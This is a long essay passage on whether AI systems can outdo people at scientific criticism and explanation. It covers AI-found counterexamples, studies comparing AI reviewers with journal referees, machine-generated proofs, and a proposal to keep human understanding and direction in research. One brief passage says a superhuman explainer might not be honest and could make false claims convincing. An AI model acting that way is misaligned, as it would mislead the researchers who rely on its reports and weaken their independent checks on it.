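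*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), which presents more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro in a year, points to a reason for this success. A proof has to cover every case, while a refutation needs only one. The result is often easy to check as well. Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

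27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

which anyone with a calculator can confirm.

A valid counterexample can leave the main idea of a conjecture intact. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a model that used a single-point network to refute a conjecture about networks. The model called this a "literal counterexample". Other answers listed small changes to the conjecture that would rule out their counterexamples. As with Lakatos's hollow cube, someone has to decide whether the counterexample shows that the idea is wrong or only that the conjecture needs another condition.

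AI systems are most clearly superhuman at this kind of criticism, finding counterexamples. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, and AI systems refuted both with constructions that others could check. They found counterexamples that the best human experts could not, though this doesn't mean they can find one for every false conjecture.

### Methods and assumptions

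Kim and colleagues compared AI reviewers with journal referees on 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging whether 2,960 criticisms of these papers were correct, important and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60% of the time, compared with 48% for each paper's best-rated referee and 36% for its worst-rated. GPT-5.2 was correct less often than the best-rated referee (86% against 92%), but its correct criticisms were more important on average.

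One AI reviewer examined the code behind a method for simulating molecules and found that the code passed a table of numbers to a standard routine that fails when the rows are no longer independent. The rows could lose their independence as the simulation added similar molecular shapes, and the reviewer reported that a small test made the routine fail. A human referee of the same paper asked for a comparison with another method and suggested a further application.

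GPT-5.2's lead over the referees is less clear than it looks. It could choose its five best points, while the referees had no limit and one listed 72. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best referee only 49% of the time. The best of a paper's two or three referees also may not be among the best in the field. The AI reviewers often failed to understand a specialism's conventions, lost track of long papers and exaggerated minor problems. But these models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

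Gomenyuk (2026) reported in October, in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, that language models had beaten people at detecting methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. The significance of this result depends on how many false alarms the models raised, since a critic that objected to everything would catch every error, and on whether the people were leading experts on trial design. For now, AI systems seem as good as many referees at challenging methods, and perhaps better at spotting standard mistakes, but they have not yet been shown to be superhuman.

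AI systems can also criticise peer reviews. At the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, a system gave feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, to make them clearer and more useful to authors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions. They evidently found many of the suggestions helpful, but this doesn't show that they judged the papers more accurately.

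### Importance and rival accounts

The AAAI-26 survey suggests that AI reviewers are better at technical detail than at judging importance. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews emphasised minor issues more, and the most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. Only 14% of the reviewers and organisers who responded said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

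Biswas and colleagues found a similar result in a test with planted faults. The AAAI system caught 76% of faults in correctness but only 45% of faults in significance. Its significance pass had caught 53% of the significance faults, so the system sometimes detected a problem but left it out of the final review.

Another approach is to compare AI scores with human decisions. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that its AI reviewers score a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 78% of the time. But the human decisions are unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer with better judgement than either committee would still often disagree with them.

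Chandra and colleagues describe the same weakness in physics. When they asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that physicists would probably find uninteresting. When a problem proved too hard, the agents were also poor at finding an easier one that was equally interesting. Both observations are personal impressions rather than measurements. With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. That task is a little like proposing a theory to explain data, though the intended answer also relied on a loose reading of the question.

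None of this evidence shows that AI systems are superhuman at judging importance. These studies also do not test whether a system can propose a better rival theory, the kind of criticism that finally displaced Newton's account of Mercury's orbit.

### When several critics agree

Agreement between AI critics is stronger evidence of a flaw when the critics make independent errors. Suppose we have two critics like the one in the table, and count only the papers to which both object. If their errors are independent, both will object to 64 of the flawed papers and about 2 of the sound ones, so precision rises from 64% to about 97%. If they always object to the same papers, precision stays at 64%.

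Different language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably related. Idrissi asks two or three models to find faults in a promising argument and finds their objections useful, but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models tended to name similar limitations in papers on microbes and cancer, while experts named different, complementary ones.

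Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of those from two human referees. The AI reviewers' shorter lists exaggerate this gap. One shared point is about 6% of the 16 pairs formed by two AI lists of four criticisms, but only about 1% of the 81 pairs formed by two human lists of nine. Even so, the figures suggest that two AI reviewers shared most of their points, while a human referee raised only about a quarter of another's. Some of the shared AI points were correct, so this overlap doesn't directly measure how often the models make the same mistakes.

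Giving critics different tools may make them more independent. In astrophysics, Skepthical was the best system at finding errors in citations, and Claude Code was the best at finding errors in numbers. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, within each of these error types, the two systems caught the same errors barely more often than expected by chance. Skepthical had to read the cited papers, while Claude Code could have looked them up but never did.

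Related mistakes can also distort the tests, because researchers often use a language model to judge whether a critic found the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies to reduce this risk, but a person checked the panel's judgments on only one paper.

### When the critic knows more than its judges

Human judges also make mistakes. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists who judged the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time. If both make mistakes equally often and independently, their 14.2% disagreement rate implies that each is wrong about 8% of the time (2 × 0.077 × 0.923 ≈ 0.142). They would then rate even a perfect critic correct only about 92% of the time, which is the score the best human referees got. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the study could not have detected a critic that was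 correct much more often than those referees.

Planting errors in a paper avoids part of the problem, because researchers know in advance what the critic should find. But when the critic objects to something else in the paper, someone still has to decide whether the critic is wrong or has found a real error that everyone had missed.

Judges can sometimes confirm an objection that they would never have found. The physicists in TheoPhysEval could recognise their errors once they had seen a different answer and rechecked their calculations. If judges can't follow a critic's reasons, they need evidence that doesn't depend on their own opinion. In mathematics, the critic can supply a formal proof that a claim is false, and a proof checker can verify it. In the natural sciences, researchers can repeat an experiment without the suspected fault and see whether the result changes.

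Judgements of importance have no such check, so researchers would have to wait to see which results others use. AI reviewers could also make their own predictions come true, because papers they dismiss might never attract readers or funding. To avoid this, researchers could have an AI reviewer predict which results will matter, hide the predictions from editors and funders, and check them ten years later.

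## Arguments about whether AI explanation can surpass ours

People also argue from general principles, because measuring current systems can't show what later ones could do. They are often arguing about different claims, since "superhuman explanation" can mean explaining results to people better than any person does, or having explanations that no person could follow. A good argument about one may be irrelevant to the other.

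### From proving to explaining

Many people find it hard to believe that systems so good at proving theorems will stay bad at explaining them. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems keep gaining abilities that experts had thought were out of reach or many years away.
2. Finding a hard proof takes some of the same abilities as explaining it, such as seeing which step matters.
3. Nobody has found anything about explaining that would stop the same kind of progress.

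They conclude that AI systems will probably explain better than people before long.

The first premise has a good record. *Knowledge Collapse* (Boston Review, 2026), which criticizes such reasoning, reports that a version of it circulating among mathematicians starts from Go, which people said AI could never solve. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

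Go fits the second premise poorly, though. Go programs have played better than any person for about a decade, and the standard ones still give no reasons for their moves. This shows that a system can become superhuman at a task without becoming able to explain it. Nobody trained these programs on language, so the example leaves open whether language models could learn to explain.

Language models already do some explaining. Idrissi asks them to explain unfamiliar mathematics, though with considerable supervision. Willison (2026) notes that when OpenAI announced ten proofs last summer, it also published a document in which a model reconstructed how each proof was developed, using reasoning that OpenAI had not released.

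Such documents matter because of a worry that Gowers raised in August. When he worked with GPT-5.6 Pro on open problems, it would often report that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, "which sounds very promising until it has happened five times". The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports Gowers's suggestion that models are bad at recognising good approaches because they learn from published proofs, which leave out the dead ends and "hide the thought processes of their discoverers". But a model's own searches are full of dead ends, and developers can keep the records and train on them. That might make later models better at choosing approaches. It wouldn't necessarily make them better at explaining, because how someone found a proof can be very different from why the theorem is true.

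The best reply to the argument from continuity is that AI has progressed fastest where answers are easy to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Even Yudkowsky, who is alarmed by the Riemann proof, expects its methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Researchers can check a proof by computer without waiting for a reader, but if they test readers a month after they have studied an explanation, they get about twelve rounds of feedback a year, however fast the system writes.

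This reply gives a reason to expect explanation to lag behind proof, but it doesn't show that explanation will never catch up. We can test whether a reader can solve new problems, though the test is slow and expensive.

Training an AI system to explain things is much quicker when the learner is another machine, so AI systems might become very good at explaining things to each other well before they are good at explaining things to us. If so, they might produce explanations that no person could follow before they produce better explanations for people.

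### What a proof is for

Philosophers have objected to the machine proofs of 2026 on quite different grounds. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, start from what proofs do for the people who read them. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word.
2. It can do this only if people can share it and understand it.
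3. Nobody understands the 17 million lines of Lean code that Alpöge released.

So the code doesn't do the job that mathematicians have always wanted proofs to do.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) had reached a similar view in February, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They define a proof's epistemic value as how well it suits the roles proofs play in mathematical practice. They argue that being translatable into a formal system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have this value.

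Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem is a good example of an incorrect proof that was still valuable. Percy Heawood found a gap in it eleven years later, but Appel and Haken's proof builds on Kempe's method of swapping colours along a chain of neighbouring regions.

Critics of formal proof often cite a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav to argue that correctness isn't enough. Rav imagined that mathematicians had an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought this would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson similarly conclude that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics.

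De Toffoli and Duede's point about taking someone's word is weaker than it looks, because dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code themselves and so relied on software, not on Alpöge. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, says that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is changing this. An astronomer who sees a moon through a telescope has to trust the lenses, but isn't taking anybody's word that the moon is there. The code's main shortcoming is its lack of insight. Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

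These arguments seem to limit only what we should call the work of AI systems, not what the systems can do. If we reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can follow and call Alpöge's code a certificate, as Gamburd does, the theorem is just as well established, and a system could still write the intelligible proof. Each of the two papers sets a standard for that proof, but neither standard requires a human author.

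Weatherall and Wolfson make one remark about ability when presenting Rav's reasons, which is that automated theorem provers aren't the kind of thing that can have new ideas. That may be true of programs that only manipulate formal symbols, but it fits the systems of 2026 badly, since OpenAI's produced their Navier–Stokes argument in ordinary mathematical language and only then translated it into Lean. We can read such arguments to find out whether their ideas are new.

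The choice of definition matters more for explanations that no person could follow. If explaining means giving some person understanding, such explanations can't exist. A machine could still use a theory that nobody can follow to predict experiments and answer new questions, but we would just have to call the theory something other than an explanation.

People on different sides of this debate largely agree about the goal. Jeremy Avigad is a prominent defender of the view that a correct informal proof corresponds to a formal one, which Weatherall and Wolfson attack. Yet Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, also holds that we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people have to make the discoveries themselves. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, notes that recent petitions and opinion pieces say understanding must come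 through slow, contemplative work. Juhász would rather expand public understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. Lei and Ren's simplified Navier–Stokes proof supports Juhász's position. A machine had found the theorem first, but Lei and Ren still did a lot of slow work and learned things they hadn't learned from the original paper.

### Sarnak's test

A system that explained deep mathematics better than anyone would probably need to invent concepts as well as use existing ones. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that was straightforward to prove, but only after the hard work of sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. If AI systems can only recombine concepts learned from people, they will miss explanations that depend on new ones. Peter Sarnak and Timothy Gowers have each proposed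 a test of whether AI systems have this kind of originality.

Sarnak's test, mentioned earlier, requires a prover to settle a conjecture of Ramanujan's without outside data or theory. Gamburd reports that Sarnak calls it the AlphaZero test, after the program that taught itself chess.

The conjecture takes only a few lines to state. Multiply out the infinite product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

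and the result begins x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴. Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the coefficient of xᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 2 the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. For p = 3 they are 252 and about 842. A computer can check as many primes as we like, but a proof has to cover all of them. Ramanujan made the conjecture in 1916. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974, using a large body of geometry that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built in the meantime.

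Sarnak predicts that a prover without access to such theories would fail, and that one with access would produce "elementary statistical derivatives" of them, much as the chess program Stockfish extends human chess theory.

Sarnak's prediction remains untested, because all the systems behind the results from October to December had learned from the mathematical literature. Gamburd had already made this point about the Navier–Stokes proof in September, which in Sarnak's terms was Stockfish rather than AlphaZero. The same applies to the Riemann hypothesis, since Claude had read far more number theory than any person and had Alpöge to guide it.

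Sarnak wrote that if a prover passed, mathematicians would know that statements of great interest were true without understanding why, and would "have to rethink what mathematics is". The Riemann proof put them in that position anyway in November, even though it came from a system that had all the human theories available. A machine evidently doesn't have to start from zero to produce a proof that nobody can follow.

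The test is also very demanding. No person has passed it, since Deligne relied on decades of other people's work, and a system that failed might still be more original than any individual mathematician. Passing wouldn't show that a system is good at explaining, either. AlphaZero, for example, is not. But if a prover built its own theory from nothing, that theory would be an excellent place to look for explanations that people can't follow.

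### Gowers's test

Gowers's test is closer to explanation. Gowers would be impressed by proofs whose methods surprise mathematicians at first but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". The methods should also be unlikely to be found by luck. Gowers admits this is hard to make precise but thinks we'll recognise such a proof when we see it. A method can seem natural only to someone who understands it, so a proof can't pass the test until it has been explained to somebody.

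In the same post, Gowers argued that AI systems were not yet better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, because they work so fast that there would otherwise be a much bigger flood of results. Two months later OpenAI released 722 papers at once. That looks like a flood of theorems, but not of explanations. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the papers unreadable and says that a journal would reject them without review. It also counts three withdrawals and twelve corrections by mid-October, only about 2% of the total, though any mistakes not yet found would add to that.

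The most important October result is also the best candidate for passing Gowers's test. The zeros that matter for the Riemann hypothesis are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis is true, they all have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's systems proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by showing that the real part is never more than 7/8. Before that, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

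Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had unpacked the proof within two weeks. The proof connected old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) summarises the central step, which converts a sum that nobody could control, involving a thin family of sixth-power symbols, into a sum over a quadratic family. Mathematicians already knew that the terms in the quadratic sum mostly cancel on average.

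Other papers soon put the method to use:

- *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) feeds the result back into its own proof. Once we know that there are no zeros beyond 7/8, some of the estimates improve, which moves the boundary closer to 1/2. The paper then repeats the process.
- The author of *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) used AI interactively to read and understand OpenAI's argument, and then thought of a refinement. However, an AI system also helped develop the new proof, and the author hadn't independently verified the parts of OpenAI's proof on which it depends.
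- *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gives a shorter proof of a much weaker version, with 599/600 in place of 7/8. A person had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the person improved it.

People extended the proof instead of merely accepting it, which is good evidence that they could learn from it. It is less clear how much of the explaining an AI system did. Experts had to explain the original paper, but in the second case a reader used AI for some of that work. By Gowers's standard, the method is certainly surprising, and the experts seem to find it intelligible. Whether it is new depends on whether a new combination of known ideas counts. It probably should, because a lot of excellent human mathematics is like that.

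A second candidate concerns Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open. The obvious way to prove that no program can decide this either is to find an equation that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions. A program that worked for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. But nobody could find such an equation.

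OpenAI's paper gets round this. As Xie describes it, the proof assumes there is a program that decides the question for fractions, then alternates between two searches. One tries whole numbers in the equation, looking for a solution. The other uses the assumed program to run a series of finite tests, and an equation with a whole-number solution would pass them all. The hard part is proving that an equation with no whole-number solution eventually fails a test. One of the searches must therefore stop, which settles whether the equation has a whole-number solution. No program can settle this for every equation, so the assumed program can't exist.

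A reader can follow this strategy in a couple of minutes, and it seems natural in hindsight. If the paper is right, the strategy may be closer to what Gowers had in mind than the quasi-Riemann proof is. But the result had no Lean proof when Xie catalogued it in October. Xie labels the approach "new", meaning a literature search found no precedent. An AI system did the reading and searching, so an expert in the field might know of a precedent it missed.

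Xie looked at 38 groups of OpenAI's papers in this way and found several devices that appeared to be new, at least one of which may be useful elsewhere. One OpenAI paper used a lemma to show that certain problems need large circuits of logic gates when the circuits have three layers, and Xie reports extending this to any fixed number of layers. Xie did not find a new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, frameworks that changed how people think about large parts of geometry and number theory. That fits Sarnak's expectation about derivatives of existing theories. But the survey covers about a tenth of the release, and it may take years to recognise that a lemma is the beginning of a theory.

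It is too early to apply Gowers's test to the full Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to the AlphaGo move that astonished professional Go players in 2016. However, the players could start discussing why that move was good straight away. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks mathematicians will probably need years to distil and reconstruct the ideas in Alpöge's proof. Nobody can say whether those ideas are natural until that is done.

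A machine would therefore fail Gowers's test if no person could ever follow its explanation, however profound.

### Results that may have no explanation for people

Even a perfect explainer can succeed only if its readers are able to follow. This suggests an argument that there is a ceiling on how well any system could explain things to us:

1. Some true results have no explanation short and simple enough for a person to follow.
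2. No system can give people an explanation that doesn't exist.

So some results will stay beyond us, however good AI systems become, and only machines could have explanations of them.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the first needs care. Logicians have shown that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs within a given formal system. One example, from Pudlák, is the statement that a system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. But that theorem has a very short explanation. If we accept that the system is consistent, it has no proof of 0 = 1 of any length. The proof within the system is long only because the system can't prove its own consistency, so this short argument isn't available there. A theorem with no short proof in one system may therefore have a short explanation that uses an assumption from outside it.

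A long first proof does not show that a theorem has no short explanation. Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Yet Sernau, Claude and colleagues cut the Lean proof by more than 99.5% in five days. Gamburd compares a proof that nobody has read yet to a promissory note and one that nobody could read to an article of faith, but it can be hard to tell at first which we have.

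In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can, in principle, understand anything that can be explained. Any ordinary computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks that any mind that can create explanations can likewise understand any explanation. Another mind might be faster or remember more, but we can make up for that with writing and computers. If Deutsch is right, AI systems could surpass us only in speed, memory and the quality of what they write.

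Deutsch's claim could be true and people could still be severely limited in practice, because they don't have unlimited time. The comparison with computers is also incomplete, because a patient person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a program without any idea what it was for. That wouldn't be understanding, and neither is checking a proof line by line. Deutsch would say that understanding means creating the explanation in one's own mind, which is surely right, but the comparison doesn't show that people can always do that.

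Pierucci and colleagues help to separate ideas that people would probably never think of but can understand once stated from distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They are more interested in the second kind, but much of what an AI system could usefully explain to us may be of the first. The strategy for Hilbert's tenth problem and the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero seem to be examples of the first kind, although people might have found them eventually.

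Pierucci and colleagues use a mathematical argument to support the possibility that trained models might use distinctions people can't grasp. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but there are infinitely more ways to divide up an idealised space of internal states, so most of the divisions have no description. This shows little about real networks, because a real network runs on a finite list of numbers, and that list describes every distinction the network makes. The list is too long and complex for a human reader to use, but the distinctions are still describable. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions that people can't grasp.

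AI systems also face limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* shows how quickly the number of provable statements grows. If we start with ten statements and join every pair with "and", we get about 100 new ones. Repeating this with the new statements each time gives 10,000, then 100 million, and after seven steps roughly 10¹²⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No AI system could look through them all, so it has to choose which ones to explore, as mathematicians do. The paper concludes that people will always have directions left to explore.

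Like us, a machine needs to name the pieces its theories reuse, because it can't get far by writing everything out in full. A bigger memory doesn't remove this need. If we name each of the 1,024 ten-letter strings in a two-letter alphabet, we can write any text in that alphabet in a tenth of the space. Naming all of the roughly one million twenty-letter strings lets us write it in a twentieth, so a thousand times as many names only halves the length. Where mathematics has no pattern to exploit, a machine with a vast memory would therefore soon struggle nearly as much as we do. Where there is a pattern, the machine's theory would be compressed, and people would have at least some chance of learning it.

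They might still not have the time. A person who learned ten new concepts a day could master a theory with 10,000 of them in under three years, but a theory with ten million would take more than 2,700 years. A thousand specialists could divide it up and learn 10,000 concepts each, which is roughly how people already cope with the whole of mathematics. But each would understand only a part, and would have to rely on the others, or on the machine, to know how the parts fit together.

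## What human judgement would still have to do

If machines came to lead discovery, human scientists would need some other reason to carry on. Ted Chiang imagined one in *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a short story in the form of a scientific journal article. The leading scientists in the story are metahumans, people enhanced by gene therapy before birth. Nobody has sent the journal any original research for 25 years. Instead, human scientists interpret the metahumans' work by translating their publications and taking their devices apart to learn the principles behind them. The narrator thinks human scientists should continue, partly because metahumans may overlook questions that matter to everyone else. For example, they might never think to look for a treatment that would let ordinary adults gradually catch up.

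Some mathematicians now expect to do a similar job. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human work. But Chiang's interpreters have work because the metahumans don't explain themselves to ordinary people. A machine that was superhuman at explanation would leave human interpreters much less to do.

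### Which roles depend on AI's weaknesses

Some proposed roles for human scientists depend on AI systems' current weaknesses. Others depend on the value of people understanding the world, the need for an independent check, or people's authority to decide what research is for. Only the first of these reasons for involving people would disappear if AI became superhuman at explanation and criticism.

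| Proposed human role | What it mainly rests on | If AI were superhuman at explanation and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting opaque proofs and supplying missing citations | AI systems often do this badly | Would lapse |
| Finding errors in papers | AI systems miss errors and raise false alarms | Would lapse, except as an independent check |
| Learning results, using them and teaching them | The value of people understanding | Would remain, but become easier |
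| Confirming what an AI system reports | The need for an independent check | Would remain until people could confirm its reliability in another way |
| Choosing questions and deciding how to use the answers | Authority over ends | Would remain |

Judging importance rests on two of these grounds. Predicting which results other scientists will use is a skill, and AI systems may become better at it than people. But deciding whether a rare disease deserves more money than a particle accelerator is a choice about what to value, and being good at prediction doesn't give anyone the right to make that choice.

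People would still need to check claims independently, because a good explainer isn't necessarily honest, and a superhuman one could presumably make a false claim very convincing. People can check a result without understanding it, but they have to know what the check covers, and someone has to read the formal statement or design the experiment.

### A test for delegating research

In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for a human role in science while assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at its core tasks. Better models would therefore not undermine their argument. They do not assume that such systems share our values.

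Heidari and Mohseni start from the idea that science exists partly to give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world, and that this understanding should serve human ends. No one person has to understand everything, but people must understand it between them and teach new researchers to do the same. Heidari and Mohseni think this understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets people notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on, and decide together what to do with what they know.

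The test for whether researchers may delegate a task to AI has two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. The public institutions and communities that research affects decide its goals and uses, while researchers decide about hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

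*Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough* (Yang, 2026) illustrates why the second part is separate from the first. An AI system proposes a plan for sharing public services among several districts, and a proof checker confirms that no other permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long. They want a different requirement, such as a limit on waiting times, and aren't disputing the proof. Experts can use the same AI system to find out what that requirement would cost.

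Heidari and Mohseni accept that a better AI system might have known in advance what the residents would want, but they compare the case to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They concede that scientists and funders currently choose most questions with little input from the people affected, but see this as a reason to involve more people.

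How much researchers can delegate depends on where their understanding comes from. In a systematic review, it comes mainly from synthesizing the studies, so an AI system can search for and screen them. In ethnography, the relationship between researchers and the people they study is the method, so an AI system can't replace the researcher without changing the research. Researchers can delegate the most when they are checking that work they already understand reproduces correctly.

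Heidari and Mohseni try to base their recommendations on what other people can observe. Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or merely approved the one an AI system ranked first, so they ask for a named researcher who can give reasons for the choice and has real authority to reject the system's proposals. Examinations, talks and replies to reviewers can show whether researchers can defend their work without AI.

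Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the original wording of the paper's two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes, and identified four of the main objections. Heidari had already written the thesis and outlined the argument without AI. By the paper's own standard, what matters is whether its authors can defend the test without Claude.

### Who should review a paper

Heidari and Mohseni recommend that AI systems used in peer review openly do mechanical checks, such as those of statistics, code and references. A human reviewer, whose name the editor knows, should evaluate the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. AI systems may replicate published work, but criticism after publication should still come from people.

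Human reviewers are worth keeping because peer review tests whether other people can understand a contribution and whether it matters to them. An AI system could catch every error in a paper and still not settle either question. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want reviewers to say what they can't follow, even when the prose is fluent. They also expect that journals will have to limit how many papers each author submits, because human reviewers are scarce.

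Restricting AI to mechanical checks is harder to justify, especially if AI is better at science than people are. AI reviewers already match many referees at some kinds of criticism. If journals ignored their deeper objections, they would publish some errors that AI could have caught. A person can also understand an objection and take responsibility for it without having thought of it. Heidari and Mohseni describe their recommendations as defaults and invite people who disagree to go back to the test. This seems to permit AI criticism of any depth, as long as people can assess it.

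The human reviewer has good reason to read the paper before seeing the AI system's verdict, though. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. A reviewer who has already seen an AI system's verdict is therefore not a very independent check on it.

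### Keeping track of what people understand

Even careful researchers can't keep up with AI systems that produce results faster than people can study them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore propose that papers label each finding as only "verified" or also "understood", depending on whether people can explain and contest it as well as check it. There are four rules for managing the gap between the two:

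- Authors who report an AI-found result state whether any person can explain why it holds.
- Authors whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands say so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that affect decisions about human ends.

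Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap as one measure of how dependent a field is on AI. But the share of findings that people understand can fall even while people understand more. Suppose a field has 100 verified findings and people understand all of them. Each year, AI adds 50 more and people manage to understand ten more. After five years, they understand 150 findings out of 350, or 43%. They may also rely on the other 200, which they can't explain. Whether that is dangerous depends on what they use those findings for, so the fourth rule probably matters more than the overall percentage.

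### Three objections

The most serious objection to insisting on human-led research is that people could die waiting for scientists to understand something when AI alone could have found a cure years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules govern what counts as understood, not what people may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it worked, and they still use lithium without one. Likewise, they could use a treatment found by an AI system once clinical trials showed that it worked, while scientists tried to explain it. Heidari and Mohseni add that people are less able to anticipate what might go wrong with something nobody understands, and that humanity must be able to repair or replace the systems on which it depends.

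This deals well with delays after a discovery but less well with delays before it. If students run experiments themselves to learn, their laboratory may find the drug later. Heidari and Mohseni accept that some delay remains, and allow an exception when speed matters so much that researchers should skip the work of understanding. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, researchers must disclose the exception, and the results must get priority for later explanation. Even then, people still decide the goals. The democratic process is the difficult condition because it can itself be slow. A government might need to agree on the rules before an emergency, as many do for vaccines.

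Another objection is that scientists already trust experts whose work they can't check, so trusting an AI system is nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when we trust a human expert, at least one member of the community understands the result, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If an AI system produces a result that no person understands, the community has no such person to question or hold to account.

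This reply is weaker against a system that explains well, since people could question the system too. But if its answers were good enough, some people would come to understand the result and would then be the experts. The difference between trusting a person and trusting a machine matters most when the machine can't explain the result well enough for anyone to understand it.

One could also count the AI system as a member of the scientific community, so that whatever it understood, the community would understand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this wouldn't give people any understanding, which is the aim they are defending. If AI systems understood the world and people didn't, people couldn't contest claims about it or explain them to each other. Heidari and Mohseni also point out that current systems can't lose a reputation or face professional sanctions, though they accept that a community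 could one day decide to give AI systems that standing.

The first part of this reply will seem circular to anyone who thinks science aims at understanding, no matter who or what has it. The practical part is stronger, because even a full member of a scientific community needs colleagues who can check its work. Some of those colleagues should be human as long as people can't independently confirm what an AI system is aiming at.

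### One treatment and one theorem

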